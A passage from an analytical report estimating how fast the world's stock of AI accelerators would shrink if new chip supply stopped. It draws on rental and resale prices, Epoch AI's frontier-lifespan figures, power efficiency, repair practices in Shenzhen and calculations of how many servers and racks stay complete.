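A reconstruction like this can estimate the age of a company's chips because public figures reflect its purchases, but it cannot count the chips that have since failed unless the company reports them. An audited table showing how many chips a company bought each year and how many of those still run would give a survival curve, which no AI company has published.

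Burry's argument relies on new designs making old chips obsolete, which would stop if new supply were cut off. Accounting lives would also have little effect on the number of chips in use, because an owner can keep using a chip after writing it off completely.

Both sides of this dispute have money at stake. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares and would gain if investors came to expect chips to have short lives, while Nvidia, CoreWeave and the large cloud companies gain if investors and lenders expect long ones. This is a reason to give more weight to the prices customers pay than to anyone's forecasts.

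### What old chips earn

Nvidia argues that chips move to less demanding work as they age, from training to inference and then to general scientific computing. Mihir Kshirsagar's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a December 2025 note from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, sets out three conditions that must hold for this process to justify accounting lives of five or six years. There must be enough buyers for the old chips, new chips must not reach the market faster than those buyers can absorb the old ones, and rents must reflect strong demand.

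He doubted all three. Nvidia's data center revenue exceeded $115 billion a year, far more than the usual buyers of older chips could spend. Each new generation of chips lowered the price of the last one. A buyer of used chips also needs power, cooling and skilled staff, and most companies that have these are trying to sell chips themselves. He had first questioned accounting lives in a post two months earlier, and he lists Burry and the writers David Rosenthal, Ed Zitron and Olga Usvyatsky as having similar concerns. His case rests on prices and product cycles, so it concerns the chips' economic life, not how soon they break.

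Kshirsagar's conclusion that rents barely covered operating costs seems too pessimistic, though his price evidence was strong at the time. H100 rents had fallen from a peak of more than $8 an hour to $2.10 in December 2025, and A100s rented for $1.35. Epoch AI estimates that an H100's electricity costs about 11 cents an hour, so its rent was about 18 times its power cost. An A100 uses less power, so its rent was at least about 12 times its power cost. Cooling, staff, buildings and idle hours take a share of the rest, but they would have to cost more than ten times as much as the electricity to use up the A100's rent.

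Attrition depends mainly on whether chips earn more than they cost to run. An owner who never earns back a chip's purchase price still has reason to keep it running, because that money is already spent. Sites with limited power are an exception. Goedecke cites a claim that Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. If so, an owner with a fixed power supply could get 2.5 times as much work by replacing A100s with B100s, even while the A100s were still profitable.

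Rents have risen since Kshirsagar's note, contrary to his view. 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026), an AI-written report on figures from the price-tracking firm Silicon Data, gives the rent of a B200 as just under $5 an hour in January 2026 and $5.50 to $5.80 in August. That is a rise of roughly 10–20%, although the report gives it as 50–80%. In October, according to 赵, rents for Blackwell chips rose on 17 trading days in a row. The investor Gavin Baker linked this to figures from DeepSeek, which implied that a GPU running its model could earn up to $38 an hour, far more than the rent.

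The evidence for older models comes mostly from people who own them. Intrator said in August that prices for older generations were at or above where they had been years earlier. In November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026) reported him saying that customers were competing for more than 130,000 GPUs whose contracts end in 2027. The headline overstates his claim, since customers who are still competing have not yet signed. Contracts for about 170,000 more end in 2028.

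Elon Musk has said that H100s now rent for more than when they were new, according to 凤凰网. Rents would have had to almost quadruple in ten months to pass the peak of more than $8 an hour, so his claim can probably be true only of a lower early price, such as the one in a long contract.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are one source of demand for old chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) estimates that running them on rented GPUs costs a company $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens (pieces of text) if the GPUs are always busy. Ornn argues that this keeps older Nvidia chips useful after newer ones appear. The firm sells data on computing prices, but it has less to gain from long chip lives than Nvidia or CoreWeave.

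### Resale prices

Resale prices are a weaker guide than rents because the resale market is so new. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reported the opening of a marketplace for used H100s and A100s only in July 2026. Rajgopal warns that prices in such a thin market swing with shortages and gluts.

*The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (Standard Mobile Company, April 2026), an article on a reseller's website, described large companies retiring GPU clusters that were barely two years old and still working, because faster chips had arrived. It quoted $2,800 to $4,500 for used A100s, roughly 30% of the $10,000 to $15,000 they had cost new in 2023. This account is hard to reconcile with Garman's statement about Amazon, although owners may differ in how long they keep their chips. A reseller also benefits if customers believe that used chips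 are plentiful.

Some owners have given up A100s. In October, a company offered a retired cluster of 9,600 on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The asking price, which also covers 4,200 processors and 300 racks, works out to about $6,200 per GPU, though a buyer may pay less.

Silicon Data's figures from September are much higher than the reseller's. They put a used B200 at 158% of its launch price and the A100 and H100 far above their values under three- or five-year straight-line depreciation. If Silicon Data counts from the A100's launch in 2020, a five-year schedule would have reduced its value to zero by 2025, so any resale price would exceed it. The B200s were only about a year old, and buyers probably paid extra because new ones were scarce and they didn't want to wait, so the premium isn't evidence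 of durability.

### Owners' behavior in a shortage

The closest thing to a cut-off so far is the shortage of Nvidia chips in China. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that the black-market price of five-year-old A100 servers tripled to as much as $82,000 in June 2026, after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about $10,000 per GPU, including the rest of the server. The price before the shortage was about $3,400 per GPU, within the range that Standard Mobile Company had quoted in April. The shortage thus brought five-year-old chips back to about the price of new ones in 2023. Buyers also converted gaming GPUs to AI work.

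Owners who can sell or rent an old chip at such prices have little reason to scrap it, which suggests they would keep working chips in service if supply stopped worldwide. Some retired chips, like those on eBay, would probably also return to service, but they would add little because the installed stock is so young. Where power is short, owners could turn old chips back on as newer ones failed and freed up electricity.

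China's squeeze was only partial, and buyers there could hope that supply would recover. A total halt would remove that hope, which should push prices higher. But a war that destroyed chip factories might also cause a recession and reduce demand for AI. Even then, owners would be unlikely to scrap working chips. Goedecke argues that AI companies short of money would keep running their existing GPUs for six years or longer because they could not afford to upgrade. If rents fell below running costs, owners might switch some chips off, but they could switch them back on later.

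High prices could also affect how hard owners run their chips. Lowering the power limit or stopping a server for maintenance would give up more valuable computing, so an owner with urgent work might accept faster wear. An owner who expected the shortage to last would have a reason to run chips more gently, because a chip that survived another three years could earn even more then. Neither China's prices nor statements from companies that can still buy new chips show which incentive would be stronger.

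## How soon chips drop out of frontier training

A chip can leave frontier training years before it leaves service, and different factors determine when each happens. In early 2026, customers were still renting every A100 that Amazon had, but Epoch AI counts the A100 among the designs that have probably trained their last frontier model.

### Epoch AI's measurement

Epoch AI defines a commercial chip design's frontier lifespan as the time from its public release to the publication of the last frontier model known to have used it. A frontier model is one that ranks among the ten largest by number of training operations when it comes out. Fourteen chip designs have trained at least one frontier model.

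Epoch AI excluded any chip design used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, because it may be used to train more. It chose seven months because, among the V100 and newer chips, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same design were that long or shorter. This excluded two designs and left twelve.

| Chip designs | Number | Median frontier lifespan | Range |
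|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3–4.5 years |
| Older than the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6–3.7 years |
| All | 12 | 2.7 years | 0.6–4.5 years |

Epoch AI prefers the figure for newer chips because developers used to spread frontier training over many designs. Designs older than the V100 trained an average of 2.1 frontier models each, compared with 9.3 for the V100 and its successors.

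The median of 3.9 years is the lifespan of a single chip, the third-longest-lived of only five designs. Epoch AI reports a sample of 149 frontier models in one passage and 88 in another, where it says it knows the chips used for 64 of them. The averages of 2.1 and 9.3 imply 60 to 80 pairings of a model with a chip design, which fits the smaller sample better. Of the 24 models with unknown chips, nine could change the results.

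Some of the method's assumptions lead it to underestimate lifespans. About one gap in twenty is longer than seven months, so a design that appears to have dropped out may be used again. Excluding the two designs still in use also shortens the median, because long-lived designs are the most likely to still be in use. The Kaplan-Meier method, described earlier for Titan's GPUs, would have kept those two designs in the calculation.

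Publication dates overstate how long a design stays in frontier training, because a model often comes out weeks or months after its training ends. The time is also measured from when the design goes on sale rather than when a particular chip starts work. If a developer installs a chip 18 months after the design's release and the design leaves the frontier at 3.9 years, that chip has spent only 2.4 years in frontier training.

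Epoch AI repeated the analysis on its full database of notable models, most of them smaller. Among the nine designs from the V100 on that had gone out of use, lifespans ranged from 0.3 to 6.5 years. The median was only 2.1 years because the larger sample includes many unpopular chips. The 6.5-year maximum is more informative because it shows that a design can train useful models long after the largest runs have moved to other chips.

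### Operations per watt

Owners remove working chips mainly to free limited electricity for newer ones, which earn several times as much per kilowatt according to Kshirsagar's note for Princeton CITP. Goedecke says Oak Ridge shut down Titan for this reason after building Summit, even though Titan could have kept running.

Suppose a data center has 100 megawatts. The number of operations it can deliver is

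operations per second = (100 MW / power per chip) × speed per chip

Power per chip has to include a share of the power used by processors, network equipment and cooling. An H100 itself draws 700 watts, but the total is 1.37 kilowatts according to *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The data center could therefore run about 73,000 H100s. Each performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training, so together they perform 72 × 10^18 operations a second. Many newer models train partly on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which this chip processes twice as fast.

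Blackwell, the next generation, has two main versions. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives 1.87 kilowatts per chip for the first, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 2.12 for the second, Blackwell Ultra. For Rubin, the newest generation, Nvidia states that a 100-megawatt data center can hold 40,000 GPUs. The A100 row uses Nvidia's chip specifications, 312 trillion operations a second and 400 watts. Its power figure also includes surrounding equipment, on the assumption that this adds the same proportion of power as for an H100.

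| Chip | Chips on 100 MW | 16-bit operations per second | 8-bit operations per second | Operations in a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 128,000 | 40 × 10^18 | Not supported | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| H100 | 73,000 | 72 × 10^18 | 144 × 10^18 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 53,000 | 134 × 10^18 | 267 × 10^18 | 4.2 × 10^26 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 47,000 | 118 × 10^18 | 236 × 10^18 | 3.7 × 10^26 |
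| Rubin | 40,000 | 160 × 10^18 | 700 × 10^18 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

The last column assumes 16-bit training at 40% of peak speed, close to what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B.

Energy efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic has improved moderately. On the same power, Rubin performs about four times as many operations as the A100 and 2.2 times as many as the H100. Blackwell Ultra is slightly less efficient than the first Blackwell because its improvements went into memory and 4-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin performs almost five times as many operations as the H100 on the same power. Nvidia's figure for Rubin assumes a data center tuned to save power, so it may overstate Rubin's advantage.

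Nvidia lists Blackwell at twice the speeds used here because it assumes that the chip can skip half of the values in a calculation. Rubin's training speeds don't include that assumption, so comparing them with Nvidia's Blackwell figures would make Rubin look slower than Blackwell at 16 bits.

A shortage of power can also keep old chips in use. A rack of 72 Blackwells needs about 135 kilowatts, while a server with eight H100s needs 11, and many older buildings cannot power or cool the Blackwell rack. Tom's Hardware cites power limits and older buildings as reasons CoreWeave can keep its A100s profitable into 2029.

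### Memory, links and software

Operations per watt explain only part of the gap between generations. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims that Blackwell Ultra produces up to 10 times as much output per watt as the H100's generation on one recent model and up to 20 times as much on another. In the table above, it performs only about 1.6 times as many 16-bit or 8-bit operations per watt. Most of the remaining gap comes from memory, faster links, shorter number formats and software.

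| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed per chip, one way | Chips in one fast-linked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 0.3 TB/s | 8 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | 8 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | 8 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 72 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 278 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 72 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 1.5 TB/s | 72 |

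The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and power draw and differs only in its memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. In September 2026 an H200 rented for $4.56 an hour and an H100 for $3.28, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news article. Customers were thus paying 39% more for 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth.

Larger models make memory and links more important. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) uses the example of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At about four bits each, the parameters take up roughly 1,490 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, while a rack of Blackwells has about 13,400. Training takes much more memory. At Llama 3.1 405B's ratio of memory to parameters, the training state of a model this size would fill 420 H100s or 117 Rubins.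 The H100s would be spread across 53 servers connected by a slower network, while the Rubins would fit in two racks.

The end of software support comes too late to explain why chips leave the frontier. Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017. Notebookcheck reports that driver release 580 is the last to support the V100's generation, and Nvidia's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists June 2028 as the end of support for that release. Epoch AI's figures show that no design from the V100 on stayed at the frontier for more than 4.5 years, so the V100 will have had at least six years of driver support after leaving the frontier. PyTorch, the most widely used AI programming library, has dropped the V100 from its newer builds but keeps it in an older one, according to its *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*. The A100 and H100 remain in all the builds.

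A chip can stay in frontier training longer if its successor takes time to become usable or if new software makes the older chip faster. Ibarra and colleagues explain that programs written for the H100's matrix units do not run on Blackwell, so engineers had to write new ones. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball found in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that nobody had yet completed a large training run on Blackwell's 72-chip racks, partly because the connections inside the racks were unreliable. A Blackwell also cost about 1.6 times as much to own as an H100, so it had to be at least 1.6 times as fast to be worth buying. In Nvidia's tests on a model the size of GPT-3, better software raised the H100 from 34% to 54% of its peak speed during 2024.

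### Obsolescence without a replacement

Low operations per watt is a reason to remove a chip only if a better chip can use its electricity. While Rubins are on sale, a 100-megawatt site that runs only H100s could replace them and raise its capacity from 144 × 10^18 to 700 × 10^18 eight-bit operations a second. After a supply cut-off, it would have no replacements, and removing the H100s would leave it with no computing capacity. The same reasoning applies to space, memory and links, so chips should largely stop becoming obsolete once supply stops.

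Owners would hold chips of several generations, which are hard to combine in one training run. Delays are common even among chips of one kind. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) found that slow participants made 42.5% of the training jobs it studied at least 10% slower. Mixing generations would delay every step if each chip got an equal share of the work, because the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones. For example, 50,000 Blackwells alone could reach 125 × 10^18 operations a second, but adding 50,000 H100s would lower the limit to 99 × 10^18. Sharing the work in proportion to speed would raise the limit to 174 × 10^18.

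Sharing work among different chips in the right proportions is difficult. *HARP* (Liang, Zhao et al., 2025) describes training a model on two V100s and four A100s. The V100s had 17% of the computing power, but when the software could divide the model into only eight blocks, it gave them 25% of the work, and the A100s had to wait for them. With 128 blocks, the V100s received 17% of the work and training was 40% faster. On clusters of up to 64 GPUs, the paper's method was 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as the best existing software.

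Limited memory can also prevent work from being divided in proportion to chip speed. *Zorse* (Guo, Daudjee and colleagues, 2025) combined V100s with T4s, which have the same amount of memory. The V100 is more than three times as fast as the T4, but on larger models its memory fills up before it has received its full share of the work. The software moves idle parts of the model to the server's ordinary memory, and it trained models up to three times as fast as earlier systems.

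These experiments were tiny compared with a frontier run. A method from Google may be easier to scale, because the chips do not all have to work in step. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided the chips into eight groups. Each group trained its own copy of the model and regularly sent its changes to a central program, which merged them. Four groups used one generation of TPU and four used another, and the slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest. When the central program waited for every group, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it waited for only one, the chips were always busy, but the model's average score on text tests fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Waiting briefly for late groups raised the score to 55.3 and kept the chips busy.

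That model had only two billion parameters, and an 18% gap is small compared with the 2.5-fold gap between an H100 and a Blackwell. An operator could narrow that gap by putting more of the older chips in each group. Epoch AI found four larger models that developers trained on more than one chip design, though it does not say whether they used the designs at the same time.

Even if mixing chip generations in one training run proved impractical, old chips could still answer users' requests and run small experiments, which would free newer chips for the largest runs. The difficulty of mixing therefore limits the size of a single run more than it limits how much of the stock stays in use.

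The reserve of uninstalled chips mentioned earlier is an exception. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in late 2026. If the owner of a full 100-megawatt site replaced its H100s with surplus Blackwells, the site would go from 73,000 chips to 53,000, but its 16-bit computing power would rise by 85%. The displaced H100s could go to any site with spare electricity.

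If the halt were only partial, competitors with access to new chips could push an owner out of frontier training even though its own chips still worked. Those competitors would get up to five times as much work from each megawatt as a company with H100s, which could no longer train models among the world's largest. The company would probably keep its H100s running anyway, because it would have no better use for the power. Cheap services from competitors might lower the rents for H100s, but these are far above the cost of electricity. This kind of obsolescence would not reduce the amount of computing the company could do, and it would not occur in a worldwide halt.

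Changes in algorithms are a more serious problem, because they could make chips obsolete without any new hardware. Rubin can train with 4-bit numbers, and Nvidia says 100 megawatts of Rubins can do 1,400 × 10^18 operations a second this way. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so 100 megawatts of H100s would still do at most 144 × 10^18. If developers learned to train frontier models entirely in 4 bits, Rubin's advantage over the H100 would grow from 2.2 times to almost ten times. Larger models would also favor chips with more memory. The H100 would be at the greatest disadvantage, because 100 megawatts of H100s hold about 5.8 million gigabytes, compared with roughly 10 million for A100s and 12 million for Rubins.

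After a cut-off, developers would probably design their largest models for Blackwell and Rubin, and the H100 might drop out of frontier training even though no new chips were arriving to replace it. But developers choose algorithms to suit the chips they can get, and an owner with many H100s would have good reason to find methods that work on them. H100s that did drop out would still be used for other work, because the newer chips would already be busy.

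Epoch AI's figure of 3.9 years thus measures how quickly developers replaced chips while better ones were plentiful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales would grow about 36-fold in 3.9 years, and a chip design from the start of that period would be unlikely to still be used to train any of the ten largest models.

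The definition of a frontier model would also stop working in a long supply cut-off. A new model enters the top ten only if it is larger than the tenth-largest model so far. If training runs stopped growing, no new model would qualify, and every chip's frontier lifespan would end by this definition, even if the chip was still training the largest new models.

The figure also cannot serve as a physical limit in a forecast, because most chips would last longer than that even if 9% were permanently lost each year.

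## Repair and salvage when new parts are unavailable

Losses after a supply cut-off would depend partly on how many failed chips owners could repair. The nearest real case is again the shortage in China. The US government banned exports of the A100 and H100 to China in 2022, and Nvidia cannot legally repair or exchange those chips there. Chinese operators have kept many of them running with help from independent repair shops.

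Smugglers still bring in new chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in about 466,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.1 million.

### Repair shops in Shenzhen

BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, describes about a dozen small companies that repair banned Nvidia chips. Two of them, both in Shenzhen, said they mostly fix H100s but also repair A100s and other models. The owners of one had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before they began repairing AI chips in late 2024. Orders grew so quickly that they set up a separate company, which repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and tests them in a room that can hold 256 servers. The other company switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them and can repair up to 200 a month.

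The larger company charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, depending on the fault. The smaller one charges about 10% of the GPU's original price. At the September 2026 rent of $3.28 an hour, rental income from an H100 would cover a $2,800 repair in 36 days.

Replacing a chip has become far more expensive than repairing one. In April 2026, The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reported that the price of a server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs had nearly doubled in a few months to about $1 million, compared with about $550,000 in the United States. By late November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) put the price at up to $3.4 million. A week later, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reported that Shenzhen resellers had run out of these servers, and buyers wanting immediate delivery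 had to settle for H200s, H100s or A100s. At $3 million a server, each GPU costs $375,000 including its share of the other parts, so even a difficult repair would be worth paying for.

Chinese operators have shown that it can be practical to use restricted Nvidia chips without the company's support, at least for the H100 and A100, some of which had run around the clock for years. Nvidia told Reuters that such use was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", which may be closer to the truth for newer systems, which are larger and more complex.

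The same industry sources said that failure rates were rising among these heavily used chips, and that an Nvidia GPU generally needs repair after two to five years. This is one of the few public hints of wear-out in AI chips, but it is weak evidence. Repairers never see the chips that run for six years without a fault, and demand for repairs would have grown anyway because China had more chips every year. The two-to-five-year figure is also the time to a first repair, so it doesn't support the idea that chips become unusable after three years.

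The repair numbers are not enough to calculate a failure rate either. Epoch AI's yearly estimates suggest that smugglers had brought roughly 310,000 chips into China by mid-2025. The two Shenzhen companies could together repair 8,400 a year, or 2.7% of those chips. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* suggested a much higher total by including all dozen repair companies. If each matched the larger Shenzhen company, they would repair 72,000 chips a year, or 23%. Both percentages assume that the companies work at full capacity and leave out the A100s that Chinese buyers acquired legally before the ban. Nobody counts the chips that owners fix themselves, strip for parts or throw away.

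### What repairers can fix

An accelerator module is a small circuit board that carries voltage regulators, connectors and one large package. The package contains the main die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Repairers can replace most of the parts outside the package. The Shenzhen companies, for example, repair fans, find faults on circuit boards and replace broken components.

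Some faults are minor compared with the value of the chip they disable. Tom's Hardware's *Busted 12VHPWR connector sidelines $30,000 H200 Hopper GPU* describes a card that would not switch on because the pins of its power connector were bent. A technician repaired the connector. A data center that could exchange the card might never have looked for the cause.

If a board is beyond repair, a technician may be able to move its working chips to a donor board. This involves melting the solder under each chip, lifting the chip off, giving it new solder balls (reballing) and soldering it to the donor board. Tom's Hardware's *Repair wizard converts an RTX 4080 into 4080 Super using BGA magic* describes this for a gaming card. The technician also planned to swap the chip that stores the firmware, because the GPU would not otherwise work with its new board. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*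 (2025) reports that independent Chinese shops were salvaging silicon from the dead boards of banned GPUs and rebuilding some of the GPUs with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. One repairer did not consider reballing difficult.

Repair can still fail because each round of heating may cause new damage. In Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery*, reballing the processor left a short circuit in the memory. In the RTX 4080 repair, the donor board had warped badly when someone removed its original chip. An H100 package is harder to work on than a gaming chip because it also contains the memory stacks.

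The stacked memory is the main obstacle to repair. A gaming card has separate memory chips around the processor, and a technician can replace them one at a time. In an H100 or Blackwell, the memory stacks share a package with the main die, and their connections are far too small for a repair shop's tools. The Shenzhen companies also offer to repair memory faults, but Reuters does not say whether that includes replacing stacked memory. Most shops probably cannot save a package with a dead stack or a damaged die.

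The GPU's own spare memory is therefore the best defense against memory faults, and Blackwell has more of it than its predecessors. According to Nvidia's *RMA Policy*, its rules for exchanging faulty GPUs, a Blackwell GPU tries to switch to a spare memory channel, if it has one left, on the third attempt to replace a bad row in one memory bank. A channel is a much larger section of the memory stack than a row. If the switch succeeds, the GPU can be used again.

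At Delta, a repair shop might have saved some of the four A100s that would not start, but probably not the two H100s with memory errors.

If chips break at an annual rate f and owners can repair a share r of them, the permanent loss rate falls to

f × (1 − r)

If 5% of chips broke each year and half of those could be repaired, permanent losses would be 2.5% a year, and 78% of the chips would be left after ten years instead of 60%. This assumes, optimistically, that repaired chips are as reliable as the others. Repairs would not require a large industry. Each million accelerators would need 25,000 successful repairs a year at first, about the full capacity of four companies the size of the larger Shenzhen one.

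### Exchange under warranty

Elsewhere, owners seldom need such repairs. Reuters' sources said that Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU under warranty, which normally lasts three years.

Before Nvidia replaces a GPU, the customer has to show that it is at fault. Nvidia's *RMA Process* (2023) tells customers to reseat the card, try a working card in its place and, if possible, test the suspect card in another machine. The results of Nvidia's diagnostic program then determine whether the GPU qualifies. For memory faults, the program must confirm that the GPU has failed to replace a bad row of memory. Under its advance exchange service, Nvidia ships a replacement before it receives the faulty unit, which the customer has to return within ten days of the replacement's arrival.

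These checks matter because a GPU that seems dead may be healthy. Exxact's *GPU Hardware Failure*, a support page from a server vendor, cites more than 90 cases fixed by replacing the GPU. But it also lists cases in which the motherboard, slot or power supply was at fault, and others fixed by reseating the card or correcting a driver setting.

In a warranty exchange, only shipping the replacement requires a stock of GPUs, and the replacement need not be new. Nvidia's warranty for workstation cards allows it to use refurbished parts or products. If new supply stopped, Nvidia could continue exchanges for a while by repairing returned units, but the pool would shrink with each unit it couldn't repair. The normal warranty would also expire within three years on every chip sold before supply stopped.

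Owners can stock spare parts before supply stops. Under Nvidia's *Enterprise Support Services*, customers who own DGX servers can get on-site spares, subject to availability. Spare GPUs help the individual owner but don't add to the world's total stock, which already includes them.

### Eight GPUs on one board

Repair and exchange deal with one GPU at a time, but a server's eight GPUs share a baseboard, and large training jobs normally expect all eight to work. If a share s of chips survives, failures are independent and nobody can move chips between boards, the share of boards with all eight still working is

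s⁸

When 95% of chips survive, 66% of boards are complete, but when 86% survive, only 30% are. An owner who counted only complete servers at that point would conclude that most of the stock was gone, although six in seven chips still worked.

Swapping GPUs between boards recovers nearly all of the capacity lost to incomplete servers. Suppose an owner has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and 6,880 of the 8,000 GPUs (86%) still work. Without swapping, about 300 servers have all eight GPUs working. If technicians move the working GPUs from 140 damaged servers into the gaps in the rest, 860 do.

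The table applies the calculation to chips that fail permanently at 5% a year.

| Years since the halt | Chips working | Complete boards, no swapping | Boards with at least seven working | Complete boards after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 66% | 94% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 30% | 69% | 86% |
| 5 | 77% | 12% | 42% | 77% |
| 10 | 60% | 2% | 11% | 60% |

Owners with few servers would do slightly worse, because their last few working GPUs may not fill a board. In practice, failures tend to cluster, for example around a hot spot or a bad power supply, which leaves more boards untouched. The figures without swapping are therefore somewhat pessimistic.

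Replacing an H100 is ordinary maintenance. Under Dell's instructions, a technician undoes four corner screws and lifts the GPU and its heat sink off the baseboard as one piece. Lenovo's *Remove an H100 GPU* calls for a torque screwdriver and a special jig. Water-cooled servers need more preparation. Lenovo's *Remove the H100 GPU baseboard* lists fresh putty pads and reusable fixtures, and Lenovo advises owners to keep the fixtures on site. An owner who hadn't bought the tools before supply stopped might have to make them, which shouldn't be difficult for a large data center.

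Service rules for the A100 are less helpful because Dell replaces the whole baseboard and tells technicians not to remove individual GPUs. In *Nvidia DGX A100 8 GPU*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user says Nvidia similarly sends a complete tray and a technician to install it. These rules make sense when new boards are available. But each A100 in these servers is a separate module, so owners who couldn't get new boards would probably try to swap single GPUs anyway.

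A server with only seven working GPUs can still do useful work. Huawei's engineers designed *ReviveMoE* for cases in which a failed accelerator never returns to the cluster. When one of 80 accelerators running the DeepSeek V3 model fails, the software moves its requests to the others and leaves it out of the network. This takes about 10 seconds, compared with 83 for a full restart. The model consists partly of many "experts", only a few of which process each piece of text, and the failed chip may have held the only copy of some of them. The engineers found the model could lose one in 32 of its experts with very little loss of accuracy.

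Answering users' requests can therefore continue on incomplete servers, which would free the complete ones for large training runs.

### Racks of 72

A Blackwell rack links 72 GPUs so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. If nobody could swap parts, 2.5% of racks would still have all 72 GPUs working when 95% of all chips worked, and about one in 50,000 would when 86% worked.

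However, the rack's GPUs sit in 18 removable trays of four. An owner could combine undamaged trays into complete racks, which would hold a fraction s⁴ of the GPUs, or 81% and 55% in the same two cases. Each tray contains two boards, each with two GPUs and a CPU, and swapping those boards would raise the figures to 90% and 74%. Moving a single GPU between boards would probably require a repair shop, so owners would recover a smaller share of GPUs from racks than from H100 servers, where they can swap every GPU separately.

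Jobs also don't have to use all 72 GPUs. If a job needed any 64 of them, 99% of racks could run it when 95% of chips worked, but only 31% could when 86% worked. At a 5% annual loss rate, setting aside eight GPUs per rack as spares would work well for about a year, after which owners would need to start moving trays.

The rack also has shared parts, including the liquid cooling and the switches that connect its GPUs. A serious fault in one of them can idle 72 GPUs, compared with eight in an ordinary server. Some of these parts are easy to replace. Nvidia's service manual for the GB200 rack (2025) lists power supplies among the parts that customers can replace themselves.

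### Shortages of other parts

The 140 servers stripped of their GPUs in the earlier example would also supply 140 sets of fans, power supplies, network cards and memory. If owners could swap all parts freely, the part with the lowest survival rate would determine the number of complete servers. For example, if 86% of GPUs and 90% of network cards still worked, 86% of servers could be complete. Another part would limit that number only if it failed faster than the GPUs and owners could not buy more.

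Network equipment is the part most likely to run short, because much of it comes from the same supply chain as the GPUs. Nvidia's support packages cover its own switches, network cards, cables and optical transceivers (Nvidia, 2025). TSMC makes the chips in Nvidia's switches, and many transceivers contain advanced signal-processing chips that also depend on leading chip factories. A war that destroyed TSMC's plants could stop the supply of all these parts along with the GPUs, while a treaty that banned only AI chips would not necessarily affect the network parts.

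Meta's Llama data showed that network faults are common enough to matter, although many of them may not have needed a new part. Owners could take equipment from clusters that had shrunk and move some GPUs to work that needs less communication. The lasers in transceivers might be harder to manage, because those in use would all be aging at about the same time.

Ordinary server memory comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which also make high-bandwidth memory. Fighting in Korea would disrupt supplies of both, while an agreed halt to AI chip production would free factory space for ordinary memory. War could also disrupt the supply of server processors, since TSMC makes AMD's and Nvidia's, though Intel could continue to make some in its own plants.

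Power supplies, fans and pumps don't need leading-edge chips, and many companies can make them. Nvidia tells owners of its DGX H100 servers to use only the replacements it supplies, but an owner who couldn't get those could look for a compatible part or have one built. Pumps and liquid-cooling connectors for the newest racks are more specialized, so they might be scarce for some months while other manufacturers learned to copy them.

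## How fast the worldwide stock would shrink

How fast the worldwide stock would shrink depends on the number and age of installed accelerators, as well as on the loss rates, repairs and swaps that affect each owner's chips. Nobody keeps a public register of the accelerators' number or age, so both have to be estimated from sales.

### Counting accelerators from sales

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power, and it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI turns this revenue into a number of chips:

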